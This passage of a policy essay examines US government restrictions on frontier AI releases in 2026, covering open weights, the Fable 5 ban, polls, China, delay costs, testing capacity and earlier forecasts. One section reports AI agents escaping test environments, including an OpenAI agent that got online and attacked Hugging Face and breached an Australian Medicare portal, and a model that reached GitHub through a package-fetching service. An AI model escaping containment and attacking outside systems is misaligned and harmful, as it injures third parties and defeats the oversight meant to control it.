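The harms also differ. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and its spread meant the government could read fewer messages. A frontier model can help its user attack someone else. The failure of the encryption controls turned out well for most people because strong encryption made online banking safer, but the spread of hacking or biological skills might not turn out as well.

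### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let a company build on an advanced model without buying access from the few developers that can train one. American firms have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, which also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

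Open models also benefit researchers, who can look inside them, retrain them and repeat each other's experiments without asking the developer. NTIA lists work on bias, auditing and safety among the benefits. It also expects a wider variety of models to reduce the risk of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products depend on the same few models and fail together. But it cautions that one very popular open model could create the same problem.

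A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. This mostly benefits organisations with good hardware, because the largest open models are too big for a home computer. Individuals can get the same privacy by running smaller models, but these are less capable.

Open weights also limit the power of the companies and governments that control closed models. When the US directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, customers around the world lost access within hours. Nobody could have cut off people who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 in the same way. A later decision to close a model, like Alibaba's, also doesn't affect copies that people already hold.

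People can keep using the models they have downloaded, but they still depend on a few companies to train newer ones as the old ones fall behind. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Beijing is using cheap open models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

### What follows from irreversible release

Nobody can withdraw access to an open-weight model once it is released, which protects a hospital that relies on it but also a criminal who misuses it. If a government delays an open release unnecessarily, it can allow it later, but it can't reverse a release it should have stopped, whereas it could with a closed model. Open releases should therefore require stronger evidence of safety than closed ones, especially for biological skills, where defences take years to build.

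Delaying a release still has drawbacks, and it may achieve nothing if another developer publishes an equally capable model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States banned American open-weight releases today, it would mostly deprive the public of models weaker than one anyone can already download from China.

A narrower American rule would make more sense. Before publishing a frontier model, a developer could retrain a copy to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and let the government check the results. Officials would block publication only if the model had a seriously dangerous ability that no existing open model has. This would probably stop few American releases now, but it would matter if an American company wanted to publish a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

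## What pushes governments towards restriction, and what holds them back?

In June 2026 US officials restricted two leading models within a fortnight, and by 8 July both were cleared for general sale. Officials acted quickly because they feared a specific danger, and the downsides of keeping the restrictions probably helped to end them. Public opinion, company lobbying and competition with China also influence governments, sometimes both towards and away from restriction at once.

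### Agents that escaped from tests

Since the summer, much of the alarm about AI has come from agents that escaped their test environments. In July an OpenAI agent escaped during a security test, got online and attacked Hugging Face, as described in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before. According to the public broadcaster KQED, an unreleased model got out of an environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages, then posted to GitHub. LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that announced serious containment failures within a few weeks.

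The victim of the Medicare portal breach was a foreign government, Australia's. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September and said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he mainly criticised OpenAI for taking so long to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

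These incidents have led governments to demand reports, audits and explanations, but no government is known to have kept a model from the public because of them. This makes sense, because a ban on selling a model does little about an agent that escapes before the model goes on sale. The US imposed its June restrictions because it feared that outsiders would use a public model to attack someone. An attack of that kind with many victims would be much more likely than these incidents to lead to another ban.

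Alarm also tends to fade. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts roughly one wave of safety fears a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. September's wave followed the Hugging Face attack and the departure of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity within the decade. Earlier waves led to few binding rules in the United States. This one may last longer because there are actual victims.

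### Polls and the November elections

Polls have repeatedly found that most Americans favour AI rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. In 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 21% worried more that it would regulate AI too much.

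Advocacy groups have asked more pointed questions and report similar results. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. When Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill switch bill in July 2026, they cited polling by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, that put support at 86%.

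These pollsters did not ask people whether they would give up a model they use. More than a billion people now use AI, and someone who wants strict rules for laboratories may still be angry about losing a favourite assistant. The Fable 5 ban was a weak test of that reaction, because Anthropic's older models kept working and the ban lasted less than three weeks. The Gallup, Pew and Future of Life Institute polls also came before Mythos, so they may understate how worried people are now.

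AI does not seem to have decided the November elections outside some local races and ballot measures, according to an analysis by the newsletter Transformer. The analysis found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. Even if AI swayed few voters, these results give members of Congress less reason to fear that industry money would end their careers if they supported regulation.

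Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, expects the president to veto the heavy regulation that new members want, since the administration says it prefers a light touch. That is a sensible prediction about bills, but the stated preference would have been a bad guide to the administration's actions in June, when Trump's officials disclaimed licensing on the 2nd and banned a model on the 12th. An administration that dislikes regulation in general may still act harshly when a particular model frightens it, and it can do so without a vote in Congress.

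### What the companies ask for

AI companies disagree about whether governments should have to approve models before release, and their leaders have changed their minds. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval for releases would be "disastrous".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved the other way, towards restriction. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes him as saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", such as California's SB 53, because rules written too early might become "safety theater". The article objected that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which left little time to start with disclosure and add binding rules later. By June, according to Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, he was comparing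 frontier models to airplanes and arguing that a release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model fails high safety standards. Amodei published this argument about two days before Anthropic's own model was withdrawn.

When a leading developer asks for binding rules, opponents have a harder time saying that regulation would destroy the industry. The request also invites suspicion, since large companies can afford compliance better than their smaller rivals. In June the libertarian magazine Reason headlined an article *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). But self-interest alone does not explain Anthropic's request very well, since the company asked for a system that could stop its own products, and the government then stopped one of them without such a system.

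The two sides have also spent heavily on politics. Investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Legislators who want to restrict releases can therefore find industry money too, though less of it.

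### Competition with China

Rivalry with China gives the US government reason both to restrict foreigners' access to frontier AI and to leave its developers alone. Trump said at the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Someone who believes this will want to keep the best American models from Chinese intelligence services without slowing the companies that build them.

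American developers have supplied evidence for restricting access. Mowshowitz reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. This alleged copying is a reason for identity checks and limits on bulk use, which need not keep ordinary customers from using the model.

The opposite argument, made in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that if the United States paused and China did not, Chinese developers would catch up and eventually overtake the Americans, and dangerous systems might come from them instead. The essay discusses two responses, holding China back and making a deal with it. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" includes a version of each, and its measures to slow Chinese developers are export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

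Competition with China is a much stronger argument against pausing development than against delaying release. A company whose model waits 30 days for a review can keep training the next one. It loses some revenue and some of what it would have learned from customers, but Chinese developers don't gain a month on it in research. A long ban would slow the company's research, because the lost revenue would have helped pay for it.

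Some people in the industry also complain that the United States now restricts its best models more than China does. Mowshowitz replies that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were as capable as China's are now. If that is right, China may tighten its rules as its models improve, whatever the United States does. The export catalogue China proposed in October is a small step in that direction.

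### What a delay costs

Frontier models are expensive to train. Dean Ball, a former Trump official quoted by Willison (2026), writes that companies recover a significant part of the training cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week that a release is delayed leaves the company less time to recover that cost.

If that period lasts six months, a 12-day delay like GPT-5.6's would take up about 7% of it, and a 30-day delay about 16%. The actual loss might be smaller, because customers keep paying for the previous model, and no leading developer loses ground to the others if the government delays them all equally. The damage is greatest when officials hold back one company while its rivals sell freely, as they did with Anthropic in June.

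Ball also argues that the companies building data centres assume American AI companies can sell to nearly the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". The White House has a stake in the building boom too, which David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had called essential to the US economy. Reviews lasting a few weeks are compatible with that business model, but permanently reserving the best models for vetted customers would not be, unless the companies could sell slightly weaker versions to everyone else, as Anthropic does with Fable.

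### Too few people to do the testing

A government that wants to approve models needs staff who can judge them. Ball wrote in June that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been under a stop-work order for most of the Fable dispute. He compared the budget of the White House science office to the price of a very fine house in Washington. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz saw "pockets of technical excellence" in both offices but wasn't sure how much power their overworked staff had.

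This seems to conflict with statements by Anthropic and the export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, that CAISI had evaluated Fable or its safeguards. Perhaps the order did not cover this work, or CAISI did it before or after the stoppage. If the order did stop the evaluation for part of June, officials banned a model while their best testers had stopped work.

A government with too few experts can still impose a crude restriction, but will find it difficult to design a careful one. A single letter was enough to remove Fable 5 from the market, while technical staff took more than two weeks to decide which safeguards would make it acceptable. Ball thinks officials without rules or expertise default to saying no. They did so at first in June, but then approved both models fairly quickly.

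Private auditors could do some of the work, but they are scarce too. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds growing agreement among safety-minded lawmakers and researchers that outside organisations should monitor AI companies. A Massachusetts proposal would give such organisations early access to models and the power to question developers. A system that strong would need more skilled people than are available, and training them may take longer than many supporters realise. In April, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommended in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulating for now and build up their capacity to act later. Washington acted in June, before it had that capacity.

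Fear of favouring large firms also holds governments back. Stan reports that in September more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its review framework. Those two groups often support AI regulation, so their complaint was about secret rules that only some companies had seen, and publishing the framework would answer much of it. Compliance costs are harder to address, but legislators can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. This fear therefore seems more likely to change who must comply than to prevent restriction.

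### Ball's case against improvised licensing

Ball accepts that the security problems are real. In *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026), published four days after the Fable directive, he imagines an America with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company warns that its cancer cure is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and the government offers a voluntary safety review. The company skips the review and sells the drug, a few patients are hospitalized, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from almost no control to rules that expert onlookers find far too strict.

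The story explains how a government that opposed regulation could end up with a ban. But a person close to Anthropic says officials tested Fable and approved it beforehand, and if so, one detail in the story is unfair to the company.

Ball's longer essay, as Mowshowitz summarises it, calls the result involuntary preapproval, run by people who did not know what their rules would be. It argues that the way to learn to use such models safely is to release them widely with safeguards that are too strict at first, then adjust the safeguards. It also argues that keeping the best AI from the public is incompatible with a democratic republic. Ball would build on the state disclosure laws and the companies' own safety frameworks. Private auditors would check the companies, and the government would supervise the auditors. Security agencies would run their own tests and help with defence.

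Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI by July, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). That connection is relevant because OpenAI had just had a launch delayed, but his arguments don't depend on it. Events have supported some of them. Anthropic released Fable with safeguards that were too strict and loosened those for biology within two months, and the White House still hasn't published its rules. Ball was too pessimistic if he expected officials to keep refusing releases by default, since no refusal has become public since July.

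### Would restriction leave the best AI to companies and the state?

The worry about democracy predates the events of 2026. When researchers proposed licences for frontier AI in July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that the plan would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to use the strongest models. He argued that everyone else would have to trust them, and would be less able to build defences or notice abuse.

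This accurately described Mythos-class AI for four days in June, when approved organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 but the public still lacked Fable. The gap is now narrower. Anyone can pay for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2, although the companies reserve certain hacking and biology skills for approved users. Writers, teachers and accountants lose very little from this, but independent security researchers may lose a lot. Howard's objection would fully apply only if the public lost all access to the best model.

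Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for its next launch has reason to keep them happy in other ways. A published standard and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but they would also make restriction more respectable and perhaps more common.

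### Resilience or approval

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI's boosters and its strongest critics both pay too little attention to what happens after a model exists. They expect capabilities to improve quickly but think the effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to work on more than aligning models and stopping their spread. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

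They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Resilience is well suited to hacking, because organisations can repair software and prepare for attacks. But the volunteers who received Mythos Preview's bug reports could not keep up with them, so for a while resilience may depend on the delays it is supposed to replace. Resilience against biological weapons takes even longer to build.

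People who want approval before release argue that a company earns the revenue from a launch while strangers suffer if the model helps someone attack them, so the company will accept more risk than those strangers would. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security. It also criticises an ad hoc White House intervention over Mythos that lacked specific authority and concrete thresholds. Ball and Transformer both oppose improvised control but disagree about how much formal control should replace it.

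Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create a new expert agency. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they compare the government's reliance on laws written for other purposes to the shortcuts programmers take under deadline, which make every later change harder. Using export law to recall a chatbot is an example of such a shortcut.

The Supreme Court has made a politically independent agency much harder to create. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three in late June, it held that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that this would apply to a frontier AI commission with the power to license training runs or restrict releases. A licence is still possible, but its supporters now have to accept that the president could control approvals. Amodei's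 comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because engineers broadly agree on how to test whether a plane is safe, but nobody has an equally settled test for a general-purpose model.

Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, brought together people who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt it. The two groups agreed on transparency from developers, independent audits, keeping AI from running critical systems on its own, and letting the economy benefit from AI. A government could adopt all of these policies and still let the public buy the newest model.

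### Do limits on release reach the laboratory?

Restricting a model's public release doesn't address the risks that arise before release, and a company that can't sell a model can usually go on using it. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) write that the models behind the summer's incidents had not been released to the public, and cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments went wrong. They want policymakers to oversee how developers conduct such research.

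Restricting release could even make the problem worse. If a developer has to wait, it can use the idle computing power for its own research, and outsiders have fewer chances to find the model's faults. The gap between what the company has and what everyone else has then widens. The effect would depend on the length of the delay, and a few weeks would not change much.

Limits on release can also restrict internal use. Lutnick's directive cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Ball cites accounts that the company had to suspend all internal use of the models. The deemed export rule caused this, and an ordinary licence to sell would not have had that effect. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both mention internal use explicitly, which suggests that legislators have noticed that limits on release can leave it uncovered.

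If the summer's escapes remain the main source of alarm, new rules will probably apply mostly to testing, security and incident reports, and customers might hardly notice them.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover. In *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", where AGI means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. He expected the mood in Washington to become more sombre around 2026 or 2027. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and expected AI companies to work with the state somewhat as defence contractors do.

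He was right about the mood and roughly right about when security officials would step in. The government project he predicted has not appeared. The agencies test and use models, while private companies still own, train and sell them. His main prediction could still come true, since its deadline is the end of 2028.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, described a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Real counterparts to several of its steps came earlier than in the scenario.

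| Step | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company withholds its strongest model | January 2027 | April 2026 |
| The public gets a less dangerous version | July 2027 | June 2026 |
| The government steps in after public alarm | October 2027 | June 2026 |

The scenario only partly resembles what happened. In it, OpenBrain says that its model is dangerous but really wants to use it for its own research, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 outside organisations. Government representatives also join a committee that helps run OpenBrain, while in reality Lutnick sent a letter and withdrew it 18 days later. The scenario correctly predicted that a company would withhold a model and that the government would intervene, but not how quickly the public would get the models back.

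The opposite forecast, that AI would never pose catastrophic risks, did worse. Ball blames the lack of a plan in June partly on people in the White House and elsewhere who had insisted on it. Mowshowitz was more successful. At the end of June, when neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was on general sale, he predicted that the White House would allow their release "after some delay", because refusing would be too painful. Anthropic restored Fable the next day, and GPT-5.6 was cleared a week later. He also thinks some limits on access to the very best models are inevitable. Kapoor and colleagues' expectation that capable models will stay widely available has held since November, but that is too short a time to be strong evidence.

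Prediction markets such as Manifold have hosted questions about whether the US government will nationalise an AI company. Their prices provide little evidence about restricted releases, because the Fable ban would not count as nationalisation. A more useful question would be whether a US agency will order a developer to withdraw a publicly available model in 2027.

The past is only a rough guide to how likely an order restricting release is. There has been one in the four years since ChatGPT appeared, and if orders arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 22%. Counting only the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives 78%. Which figure is better depends on whether 2026 was the start of a new period or a year like the others, and a single case isn't enough to tell.
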